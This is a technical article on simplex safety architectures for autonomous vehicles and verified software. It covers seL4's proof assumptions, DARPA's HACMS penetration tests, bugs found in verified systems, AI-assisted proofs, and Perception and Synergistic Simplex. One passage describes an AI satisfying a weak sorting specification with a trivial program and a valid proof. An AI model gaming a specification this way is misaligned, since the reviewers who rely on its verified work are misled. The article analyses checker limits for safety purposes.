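Competition for shared hardware can cause very long delays. In *A Simplex Architecture for Intelligent and Safe Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Vivekanandan, Garcia and colleagues cite a slowdown of more than 21 times on a multicore processor, even though its cache (a small, fast memory) was already divided between the programs. A 21-fold slowdown would lengthen a computation that normally takes 4 milliseconds to 84. For the car that approaches an obstacle at 15 m/s and may still be accelerating, the extra 80 milliseconds would add about 1.7 metres to the distance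 at which the fallback must take over. The car would cover 1.2 metres at its original speed, and the remaining 0.5 metres allow for the speed it may gain during the delay.

### Giving the core its own hardware

A verified fallback that runs as an ordinary program still depends on the operating system and the processor. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) addresses this by moving the fallback and the switching rule to separate hardware, usually an FPGA, which is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The complex controller stays on the main processor and sends its commands to the FPGA, which uses them only if the switching rule allows it. The fallback keeps running even if the main operating system crashes. Bak and colleagues applied the design to an inverted pendulum and a cardiac pacemaker, and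 tested it by deliberately introducing faults.

Running the fallback controller and the switching rule on separate hardware provides protection, but the rule still has to check for the right things. Vivekanandan and colleagues built such a system for small aircraft from two ready-made boards. The main controller ran under Linux on a fast board with a graphics processor, while the fallback and the switching rule ran on an 80-megahertz Arduino with no operating system. When the researchers killed the main controller during a simulated flight, the Arduino took over. But the rule checked only for crashes, lost connections, late commands and invalid values. It had no definition of an unsafe state, so it would have passed on a well-formed command to dive into the ground.

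*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended System-Level Simplex to deal with malware, in response to Stuxnet, a computer worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. In one case, Stuxnet drove a motor at 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, when its normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. The paper's Secure System Simplex Architecture also measures how long the main controller's program takes to run. On the test pendulum, the program normally took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a spread of about 0.6 microseconds. If malware pushes the time outside this range, the FPGA gives control to the fallback, even if the pendulum is still behaving normally.

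An attacker who imitated the normal timing could avoid this alarm, but the switching rule would still check the state of the pendulum. The pendulum's safety therefore doesn't depend on the timing monitor, which gives an earlier warning. Safety still depends on the FPGA, the people authorised to change it, and its connection to the sensors and the motor, which in the prototype ran through another small computer. The timing check may also work poorly for neural networks. Nesti and colleagues point out that graphics processors introduce highly variable delays, so the normal range would have to be much wider.

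A second board adds weight, cost and power consumption. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) describes an alternative that needs only one processor. The whole computer restarts after a fault, and a verified fallback is designed to keep the machine safe through the restart.

### Separation kernels and the assumptions of seL4

Software can also separate the two controllers. Nesti and colleagues ran both on one chip under a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into several virtual ones. One virtual machine ran the neural network, and the other ran the fallback and the switching rule. The hypervisor divided the cache between them and reserved memory bandwidth for each. This design avoids the need for a second board but adds the hypervisor to the trusted core.

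seL4 is the best-known verified program of this kind. It is a microkernel, the small part of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C code and took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took 11 more person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof. The main theorem is that an abstract specification of the kernel allows everything the C code can do. Another theorem, called integrity, is that no program can change data unless the system's access policy permits it.

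Integrity covers most of what Sha means by protection, but it doesn't guarantee timeliness. A program that saturates the memory connection can delay the fallback without changing any of the fallback's data, so it doesn't violate integrity. Other researchers have calculated worst-case running times for the kernel itself.

The developers list what else has to be true in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

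| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | They handle entry to the kernel and direct access to hardware |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code are correct | The proof begins after the kernel has loaded |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | The proof leaves out most of this work |
| Devices that can write directly to memory behave properly | Such a device could overwrite the kernel |
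| The hardware works as the model predicts | The proof is about the model |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak | Only the proof of confidentiality needs this, and the developers know that it is false for timing |
| The logic is consistent and the proof checker accepts only valid proofs | Otherwise the theorem might be false |

The compiler is not on this list because, on some processors, automatic tools prove that the compiled program matches the C code. The developers consider the last assumption much less likely to cause trouble than the ones about hardware and low-level code.

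The assumption about devices matters for learned components, which often rely on cameras and graphics processors that write directly to memory. Designers can add a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory each device can reach, but that unit and its settings then become part of the trusted core.

seL4's proofs apply only to certain processors and settings, so a system that runs on seL4 may not inherit all of them. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system whose version of seL4 is not the fully verified one and includes unverified startup code and device drivers.

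### The attacks on DARPA's helicopter

DARPA, a US defence research agency, tested this kind of separation against professional attackers in its HACMS programme. The attackers knew the full design and had the source code, but they had to work remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. For example, they could take over a quadcopter in flight, and they could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, or sent it wherever they liked.

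Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that this code had no memory errors and would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks to break in and couldn't.

The next test used mixed systems. The researchers divided the quadcopter's mission computer into two partitions under seL4, one for the security-critical software and one for Linux with an unverified camera application. Boeing's engineers did much the same on the helicopter. This time the attackers started inside the Linux partition with full administrator rights. After six weeks they hadn't escaped from it or disturbed either vehicle's flight. In an onboard attack while the quadcopter was flying, they destroyed the camera application, but everything needed for flight kept working.

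In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while compromised camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attack disabled some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Much of the helicopter's trusted core was unproved. The proof for the program that sets up the partitions covered a model of that program but not its code. The proofs for the communication software covered only one type of connection, and the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft was informal. The attacks therefore tested these parts as well, and none got through.

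The attackers had broken into every original vehicle in six weeks, so their failure to break in again in the same time is some evidence that the rebuild helped. It is not proof, and the programme excluded physical attacks on the hardware and radio jamming. The first rebuild also changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which mattered most. The test inside the Linux partition is better evidence about separation, because the attackers already controlled everything on their side of the boundary. They could still send false camera data across it, so the mission software had to check whatever it received.

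### Where the bugs were in three verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of the same data on several servers. Each had a machine-checked proof, but the researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it with duplicated network packets and interrupted disk writes, and checking whether bugs from one system also appeared in the others.

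| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code joining the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | A check in one of Chapar's client programs could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption at the wrong moment could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
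| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

Most of the bugs in the joining code came from false assumptions about the operating system or the network. For example, Verdi's server crashed when only part of a client's request had arrived, because it relied on one operating system call always returning the whole request.

In one case, the code that crashed was generated from verified code. A function in Verdi called itself once for each entry missing from another server's records, and it ran out of memory if that server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not account for limited memory.

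IronFleet's specification shows how a proof can miss something that users expect. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet contained code to ignore the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the modified program still passed verification. A bank using it might carry out the same withdrawal twice. IronFleet's developers agreed that the specification allowed a request to be executed twice, but they disputed that this was a bug because they interpreted the proved property differently.

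The study covers only three research prototypes. It also leaves out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the central part of the verifiers, so the table can't show how common those are. The count of zero protocol bugs is more meaningful, because Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for them during more than eight months of work, and mature unverified systems have many. The faulty interface code and specifications were typically only a few hundred lines, which makes them fairly easy to test. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

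### Random tests of a verified compiler

Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, had similar results. The compiler researcher John Regehr and colleagues developed Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong. According to Fisher and colleagues, this method had found 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert, by 2011.

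Six of CompCert's bugs made it silently produce wrong programs. All six were in the front end, the compiler's first stage, which the proof didn't yet cover. One made the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x) false, when it should always be true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. CompCert's model of the processor also lacked a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler generated impossible instructions, which the assembler rejected.

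The testers found no wrong output from CompCert's middle stages in about six years of processor time, while the other compilers all had bugs there. CompCert's developers later fixed the front end and extended the proof to it. When they added a larger integer type in versions 2.0 and 2.1, Csmith found missing cases again, according to a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. In these cases the compiler stopped with an error message instead of producing a wrong program.

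Verification tools have bugs too. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that random testing led developers to fix 50 bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. The testing also uncovered serious errors in commercial tools that engineers use to approve chip designs.

### Proofs written by AI

Proof assistants such as Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, reduce this risk by keeping the part that checks proofs small. A person or an AI may find the proof by any method, but the checker accepts it only if every step follows from a fixed set of rules. A correct checker therefore rejects bad proofs no matter how many an AI writes. The order check in Sha's sorting example works in a similar way.

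In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. AI agents helped write about 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days. The researchers designed the overall approach and worked closely on the intermediate specifications, but they didn't have to inspect the proofs because the proof assistant Rocq checked them.

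The proof covers several things that seL4's proof assumes, including the startup code, the assembly code and devices that write directly to memory. It also applies to the exact bytes the processor runs, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. That leaves the proof checker, the hardware model and the statement of the theorem. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the existing model of the processor. If a bug in the processor model goes unnoticed, a theorem proved about the model may not hold for the chip.

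Kaashoek and Zeldovich state their main theorem in terms of what a user sees. If someone types "echo hello world", the system can output only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so they ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it responds. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program reading another's secrets, though someone who hears only that xv6 "is verified" could easily assume that it does.

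A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem matches its author's intent. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, an AI could submit a program that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof. Such mistakes are common even in specifications written for other researchers to use. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports defects in 16 of the 189 specifications in one benchmark and 18 of the 161 in another. The true rates may be higher, because these counts include only the defects that the researchers found.

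Tests can catch some of these errors. For one of the benchmarks, running the specifications on example inputs and outputs revealed 13 defects in nine minutes. Fonseca and colleagues recommend adding bugs to a verified program. If the buggy program still passes verification, as IronFleet's did, the specification is probably missing something.

Independent review can catch some errors in the parts a proof doesn't cover. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built verified programs that check the answers of other software. Human and independent reviewers found defects in the specifications, some of which came from published standards, and errors in trusted code that the agents' own tests had missed. But no human read the parsers, which translate each problem into the form the checker uses. If a parser mistranslates a problem, the checker can correctly verify the answer to a different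 problem.

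## When the core relies on learned perception

The switching rule in the braking example compares the car's stopping distance with its distance to the obstacle. Engineers can verify the comparison and measure the brakes' performance. But in driverless cars a neural network usually locates the obstacle, and if it gets the location wrong, the rule produces the wrong decision even though the rule itself is correct.

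The car in that example travels at 15 m/s and needs 29.1 metres to stop. Suppose its detector can overestimate distances by up to 10%. When the detector reports 29.1 metres, the obstacle may be only 26.4 metres away, in which case the car hits it at 5.6 m/s. The designer can prevent this by raising the threshold by 10%. The fallback then takes over at a reported 32 metres, when the true distance is still at least 29.1.

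This remedy works only if the error has a known limit. If the detector misses the obstacle altogether, it reports no distance, so the rule has nothing to compare with its threshold, and raising the threshold to 32 metres or even 300 makes no difference.

Several fatal crashes have involved missed obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four crashes of vehicles under automated control, all with published investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an obstacle, which was a truck in one crash, a white semi-trailer in another and a crash attenuator (a roadside barrier that absorbs impacts) in the third. In the fourth, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The paper notes that these failures didn't necessarily cause the crashes.

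### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal rules for driverless cars have the same weakness. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

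One of the rules sets the minimum distance between a car and the car in front:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f), or zero if this is negative.

Here v_r is the rear car's speed and v_f is the front car's. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and it then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at b_f at most. The first three terms are the stopping distance from the braking example, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car never brakes harder than b_f or drives backwards.

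Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The front car needs 14.1 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is 29.1 − 14.1 = 15.0 metres. The table lists the rule's inputs.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Actual gap to the front car | Perception | Too large |
| Speed of the front car, v_f | Perception | Too high |
| Speed of the rear car, v_r | The car's own speed sensors | Too low |
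| Response time ρ and acceleration a | Set in advance | Too low |
| Braking of the rear car, b | Set in advance, perhaps for each kind of road surface | Too high |
| Braking of the front car, b_f | Set in advance | Too low |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the fixed parameters, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. If b_f, the maximum braking assumed for a car in front, were infinite, the rule would treat every such car as stationary, and traffic couldn't flow normally.

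The car has to perceive the gap and the front car's speed, because no regulator can set them. If the front car is standing still but the perception system estimates its speed at 15 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 15.0 metres when the car needs 29.1. If the system misses the front car, the car never applies the rule. A car that chooses b according to whether the road looks wet also depends on perception for b.

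*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of the model, reports a machine-checked proof that the rule for distances along a lane prevents collisions. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The theorem covers how cars move and brake, so it can't show that a car will detect the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately by having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. Their argument then depends on how rarely those subsystems fail together.

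### Perception Simplex: a detector with known limits

Perception Simplex, which Sha co-wrote, applies the simplex idea to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles using a conventional algorithm with no neural network. The safety layer brakes if it finds an obstacle that the learned system missed and the car could hit.

Bansal and colleagues made the safety layer's task much easier than ordinary perception. To avoid a collision, the layer only needs to detect which parts of the road are occupied, not whether a truck or a pedestrian occupies them. It also doesn't need to detect a vehicle hidden behind a wall, as long as it detects the wall. Underestimating a distance only makes the car brake early, but overestimates need a strict limit, which the researchers' tests set at 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. With that limit,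 the fallback in the braking example would take over at a reported 30.6 metres.

The safety layer uses an existing lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering. Its main job is to separate obstacles from the road surface:

1. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each at a fixed angle. As the stack rotates, every direction gives a column of points.
2. The algorithm assumes that the lowest point in each column is on the road.
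3. It calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next one up. The slope is 0° along a flat road and 90° up a vertical surface.
4. If the slope changes by more than 10° between one step and the next, the algorithm counts the point as part of an obstacle, along with all the points above it.

This method is simple enough that we can prove it will detect some obstacles. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit the vertical back of a parked van. The slope is 0° along the road, some angle α from the last point on the road to the first point on the van, and 90° between the two points on the van. At least one of the two changes in slope is 45° or more, so the algorithm must detect the van. According to Bansal and colleagues, nobody has managed such an analysis for a perception system based on deep learning.

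An obstacle that is too low may catch only one beam, or none. The beams spread out with distance. Two beams that differ by 0.3° are about 10 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 31 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so a distant obstacle has to be taller. Bansal and colleagues calculated the minimum height at each distance and drew a straight line that is never below it. The result is the detectability condition

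y ≥ kx + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and k and b are constants that depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The algorithm detects every obstacle that satisfies the condition. It may also detect some that don't.

The condition relies on assumptions about the physical world, all of which join the trusted core:

- Every beam that hits a solid object within range must produce a reading. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can violate this, as can smoke, dust, fog and rain.
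- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. With the lidar on Waymo's cars, this means less than 20 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle.

### From detectability to a safe speed

A car that can detect obstacles only up to a certain distance must be able to stop within that distance. Suppose a regulation requires cars to avoid everything at least H metres tall. The condition guarantees detection up to x = (H − b)/k, unless the lidar's own range is shorter. After subtracting a safety margin, the designer has a stopping distance D. If the car brakes at a rate a after a delay L, its speed must not exceed

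v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

This is the stopping-distance formula solved for speed, assuming the vehicle doesn't accelerate during the delay. In a simulation with obstacles 0.75 metres tall, braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculated a limit of 17.71 m/s (about 64 km/h), which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, so the limit came from the gaps between its beams. A lidar with more lasers would raise the limit.

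The delay in this calculation was probably too short. When the researchers timed their software, the safety layer took up to 38 milliseconds to detect obstacles and up to 10 to decide what to do. A guarantee has to cover the worst case, and a delay of 48 milliseconds would lower the limit slightly, to about 17.4 m/s.

Weather matters more. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would have a range of 10 metres, and the limit would fall to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, its range would be 1 metre. Its lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away, so the algorithm would have no road point to start from and the guarantee would not apply at any speed.

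### How well Perception Simplex worked

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars. They chose 16 clear-weather scenes at random and found 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place, and in the other 10 the detector had split a single vehicle into two.

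This is encouraging, but the 7,565 successes come from far fewer independent trials, because the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames. The scenes also contained no fog or rain, where the assumptions about the lidar are most likely to fail.

The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and from various distances. The learned system was Apollo 5.0, a driving program from Baidu. In some runs, the researchers deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of detected objects. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex did as well as an ideal car that braked from the first moment, so it collided only when immediate braking couldn't have prevented the crash, for example because the car started too close. Above that speed, it had more collisions than the ideal car.

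The guarantee has three gaps. It covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away. The proof covers the separation of obstacles from the road, but not the later steps that group points and filter out noise. A faulty filter could therefore discard a real obstacle. The safety layer also intervenes only when the learned system has failed to detect an obstacle. If the learned system detects a deer and drives into it anyway, the safety layer does nothing, because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car.

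Perception Simplex also brakes when it doesn't need to. Its safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. A neural network could supply that information, but safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs.

### Using an output versus depending on it

A safety layer can use a learned component's output as an input without depending on it. The layer depends on the output if an error in it can make the safety property fail. The order check in Sha's sorting program uses the unverified sorter's list but doesn't depend on the list being in order, because the check compares every pair of neighbouring items itself.

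*Certified Control* (2021) applies this principle to driverless cars. The learned controller has to supply a certificate, a collection of evidence that its proposed action is safe. A small monitor checks the certificate. The monitor can be simple enough to verify even if finding the evidence requires a neural network.

It is hard to find a check that is both simple and sufficient. A monitor might check that the lane lines in a certificate are parallel, but parallel lines can still be in the wrong place. According to *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), the approach is promising for lane lines on roads but uncertain for detecting objects and classifying signs. To check independently whether a sign reads 40 or 80, a monitor would have to solve most of the same problem as the learned component.

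*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) extends Perception Simplex with two links between the learned layer and the safety layer. One link uses a learned output without depending on it, while the other creates a new dependence.

The first link runs from the safety layer to the learned planner. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the obstacle's location and requests a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check and otherwise brakes as before. A correct check rejects any unsafe plan, so the planner stays outside the trusted core.

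The second link sends learned lane boundaries to the safety layer, which then treats obstacles according to where they are:

- For an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car brakes.
- For one in the next lane, it only releases the throttle.
- It ignores obstacles further away to the side.

The safety layer uses the lane boundaries without checking whether they are right, so it depends on the lane-detection network. If the network places a boundary a metre too far to one side, the safety layer may assign a stopped truck to the next lane and not brake for it.

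### The dependency graph

Bansal and colleagues represent the driving software as a graph to decide which learned outputs the safety layer may depend on. Each node is a function, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from X to Y means that Y depends on X, so a fault in X can spread to Y. Each arrow is labeled with the probability that this happens. If Y uses X's output but does not depend on it, there is no arrow. The arrows never form a loop, and every path ends at the same final function, such as the planner.

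Let M be the learned obstacle detector that the safety layer protects against. Every other learned function X belongs to one of three groups:

- **Independent:** no path along the arrows connects X and M in either direction. Lane detection is the researchers' example.
- **Upstream:** a path leads from X to M. A program that cleans up the sensor data before M receives it is upstream.
- **Downstream:** a path leads from M to X. A planner that avoids the obstacles M has found is downstream.

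Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer depend on independent functions but not on upstream ones, because a fault in an upstream function can disable M and the safety layer together. Suppose the program that cleans the sensor data deletes the points on a dark truck. M misses the truck, but in Perception Simplex the safety layer has its own copy of the lidar data and still brakes. If it received the cleaned data instead, it could miss the truck too.

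Suppose a fault in the clean-up program has already caused M to miss the truck. If the same fault also corrupts the safety layer with probability 0.3, and a missed truck leads to a crash with probability 0.5, the probability of a crash rises from zero to 0.15. Bansal and colleagues exclude downstream functions because these would create a loop in the graph, which the analysis can't handle, and they leave the question for future work.

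For an independent function, the researchers prove that Synergistic Simplex keeps one guarantee of Perception Simplex. If the obstacle detector is faulty and the lane detector is correct, the fault can't cause a failure. When both are faulty, the result depends on three probabilities:

- f₁ is the probability that a lane fault causes a failure directly, for example by steering the car into oncoming traffic.
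- f₂ is the probability that a missed obstacle causes a failure if the safety layer doesn't intervene.
- f₃ is the probability that a lane fault makes the safety layer faulty.

The failure probability is then f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a safety layer, f₁ with Perception Simplex, and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. The table shows these probabilities for the invented values f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.3.

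| Faulty function | No safety layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The two designs differ only in the last row. With Perception Simplex, the safety layer stops the car for the missed obstacle, so only the direct effect of the lane fault remains. With Synergistic Simplex, the lane fault can also disable the safety layer, and the missed obstacle then causes a failure with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of the lane fault's direct effect, the missed-obstacle failure, or both is 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.32.

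### Simulations of Synergistic Simplex

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a neural network called TransFuser++ driving the car. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them on a road with an obstacle. They ran each setting ten times, always in clear daylight with stationary obstacles and no traffic.

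With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected network crashed in all ten runs. Neither safety layer, Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex, allowed a crash, but neither finished the route because a run ended once the car had braked to a stop. With an obstacle in the next lane, there were no crashes, and the runs differed in whether the car kept going. The unprotected network finished every run, Perception Simplex finished one in ten, and Synergistic Simplex finished seven in ten. In the three runs that Synergistic Simplex didn't finish, the car stopped because the lane detector had placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's lane.

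The improvement from one run to seven is large enough to suggest that the lane link makes the car less conservative. But the experiments don't test whether the link is safe, because the researchers assumed correct lane detection and injected faults only into obstacle detection. The experiments therefore don't cover the case in the last row of the table above, where the two designs differ.

TransFuser++ can't accept instructions about where an obstacle is, so the researchers tested the replanning link separately in the nuPlan simulator. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with a missed obstacle in its lane. In these runs, the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the point where the safety layer would brake. Bansal and colleagues contrast this with the CARLA runs, in which no car got past the obstacle. The simulator and planner also differed, so the contrast doesn't show how much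 of the improvement came from the link.

### Two outputs of one network

The safety argument for the lane link requires lane detection to be independent of obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues state that TransFuser++ meets this requirement. It does by their definition, because neither output is an input to the other, but both outputs come from the same network.

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) describe their driving network, TransFuser++, in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*. An encoder turns the camera image and lidar data into an internal representation of the scene. Several smaller parts use that representation to produce the outputs, including boxes around vehicles and an overhead map. Lane markings and vehicles are two classes in the same overhead map. The developers first train the encoder on all the perception tasks together, then train the whole network to drive.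 The design comes from an earlier network, *TransFuser* (2022), which also produces its lane map and vehicle boxes from a shared set of features.

The encoder is therefore upstream of both outputs. A fault in it can make the network miss a truck and misplace the lane boundary at the same time, and the lane link then carries the fault into the safety layer. The rule against upstream functions is meant to prevent this. Synergistic Simplex forbids the safety layer from reading the encoder directly, but allows it to read the encoder's output after one more processing step.

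The effect on the failure probability can be large. Suppose the network has missed an obstacle, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ have the same values as before. The lane link then adds 0.12 times the probability that the lanes are also wrong. If lane faults are unrelated to missed obstacles and affect one frame in 1,000, the link adds 0.00012. If an encoder fault caused the miss and corrupts the lanes 80% of the time, the link adds 0.096, or 800 times as much.

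Nobody has measured the real figure for TransFuser++ in these experiments, but some evidence suggests that outputs with a shared encoder can fail together. *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes attacks on a different driving network, in which one encoder served several tasks. Altering the input to disrupt one task also affected the others. Because these attacks were deliberate, they show that a fault can spread between tasks but not how often this happens in ordinary driving.

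A stricter definition would call two functions independent only if they also have no common ancestor that might be faulty. The lane output of TransFuser++ would not meet it. A lane detector in a separate network would come closer, although the two networks might still share a camera. Even Perception Simplex doesn't fully meet this definition, because its safety layer and the learned system can use the same lidar. Bansal and colleagues handle this by assuming that the sensors work.

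### Does driving need correct lanes anyway?

Bansal and colleagues answer the objection about dependence by noting that a driverless car already needs correct lane detection. If it fails, the car may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does. They compare lane detection to the brakes. Every simplex design for cars assumes that the brakes work, and nobody considers this a flaw in the safety layer.

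The reply is right if the property is that the car never causes a crash, because lane detection then belongs to the trusted core with or without the new link. But Perception Simplex guarantees only that a car below the speed limit won't hit a stationary obstacle that the learned system has missed. The theorem that Bansal and colleagues proved in 2022 for this property has no condition about lanes, so the lane link adds a learned component to the core.

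The later paper avoids this conclusion because it describes the guarantee of Perception Simplex as covering only cases where obstacle detection is the sole fault. Bansal and colleagues can then say that the lane link introduces no new failure modes, because any case with a lane fault was already outside the guarantee. But by their formulas, the risk in those cases still rises from 0.20 to 0.32 with the values above. For example, the network might miss a stopped truck and place the lane boundary slightly wrong while the car is still heading straight down its lane. Perception Simplex would brake for the truck despite the lane error, but under Synergistic Simplex the car may only release the throttle and hit it.

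The comparison with brakes also leaves out how much stronger the evidence for trusting brakes is. Engineers can test a brake across the conditions it will meet and inspect it for wear. The researchers' evidence for lane detection is that it is a comparatively mature task and that driving systems routinely rely on it. A lane error in TransFuser++ can also have the same cause as a missed obstacle, which is unlikely for a brake failure.

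There is still a reasonable case for the link, because Synergistic Simplex is at least as safe as the unprotected network in every row of the table, and a car that finishes one route in ten is of little use. A designer who accepts the link should state the new assumption that whenever the network misses an obstacle, its lane boundaries are accurate enough to show whether that obstacle is in the car's path. Testing this would require checking the lane boundaries in many cases where the network missed an obstacle, because a lane detector's average accuracy is weak evidence of its accuracy in those cases.

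## Errors that the checker and the checked component share

A shared encoder can make a driving network miss a truck and misplace the lane boundary at the same time. Any component and its checker can likewise fail together, and how often they do largely determines how much protection the checker gives.

Two components fail independently if the failure of one gives no information about whether the other will fail. A common-cause failure occurs when both fail together because of something they share, such as an input, a design flaw or training data.

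Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 demands, or occasions when it has to act. If its checker independently misses one failure in 1,000, both fail once in a million demands. If the checker misses a tenth of the component's failures, both fail once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

As with the lane detector, the checker's average accuracy is weak evidence of how many failures it misses, so testers need cases in which the component has actually failed. If the checker catches all n of these failures, testers can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 in 10 therefore takes about 30 failures, and ruling out one above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. At one component failure per 1,000 demands, collecting 3,000 failures takes about three million demands.

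Components can also fail together without sharing any part, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each program fails once in 1,000 demands. Even if chance alone decides which hard demands each one gets wrong, both fail on 1% of the hard demands, or once in 10,000 overall. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for the probability that both fail:

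p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here p_A and p_B are the two average failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities of failure on a particular demand. Designers rarely know the value of the covariance, but it is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. The method was attractive because separate teams seemed unlikely to make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

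Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that the tests wouldn't filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

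The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two inputs.

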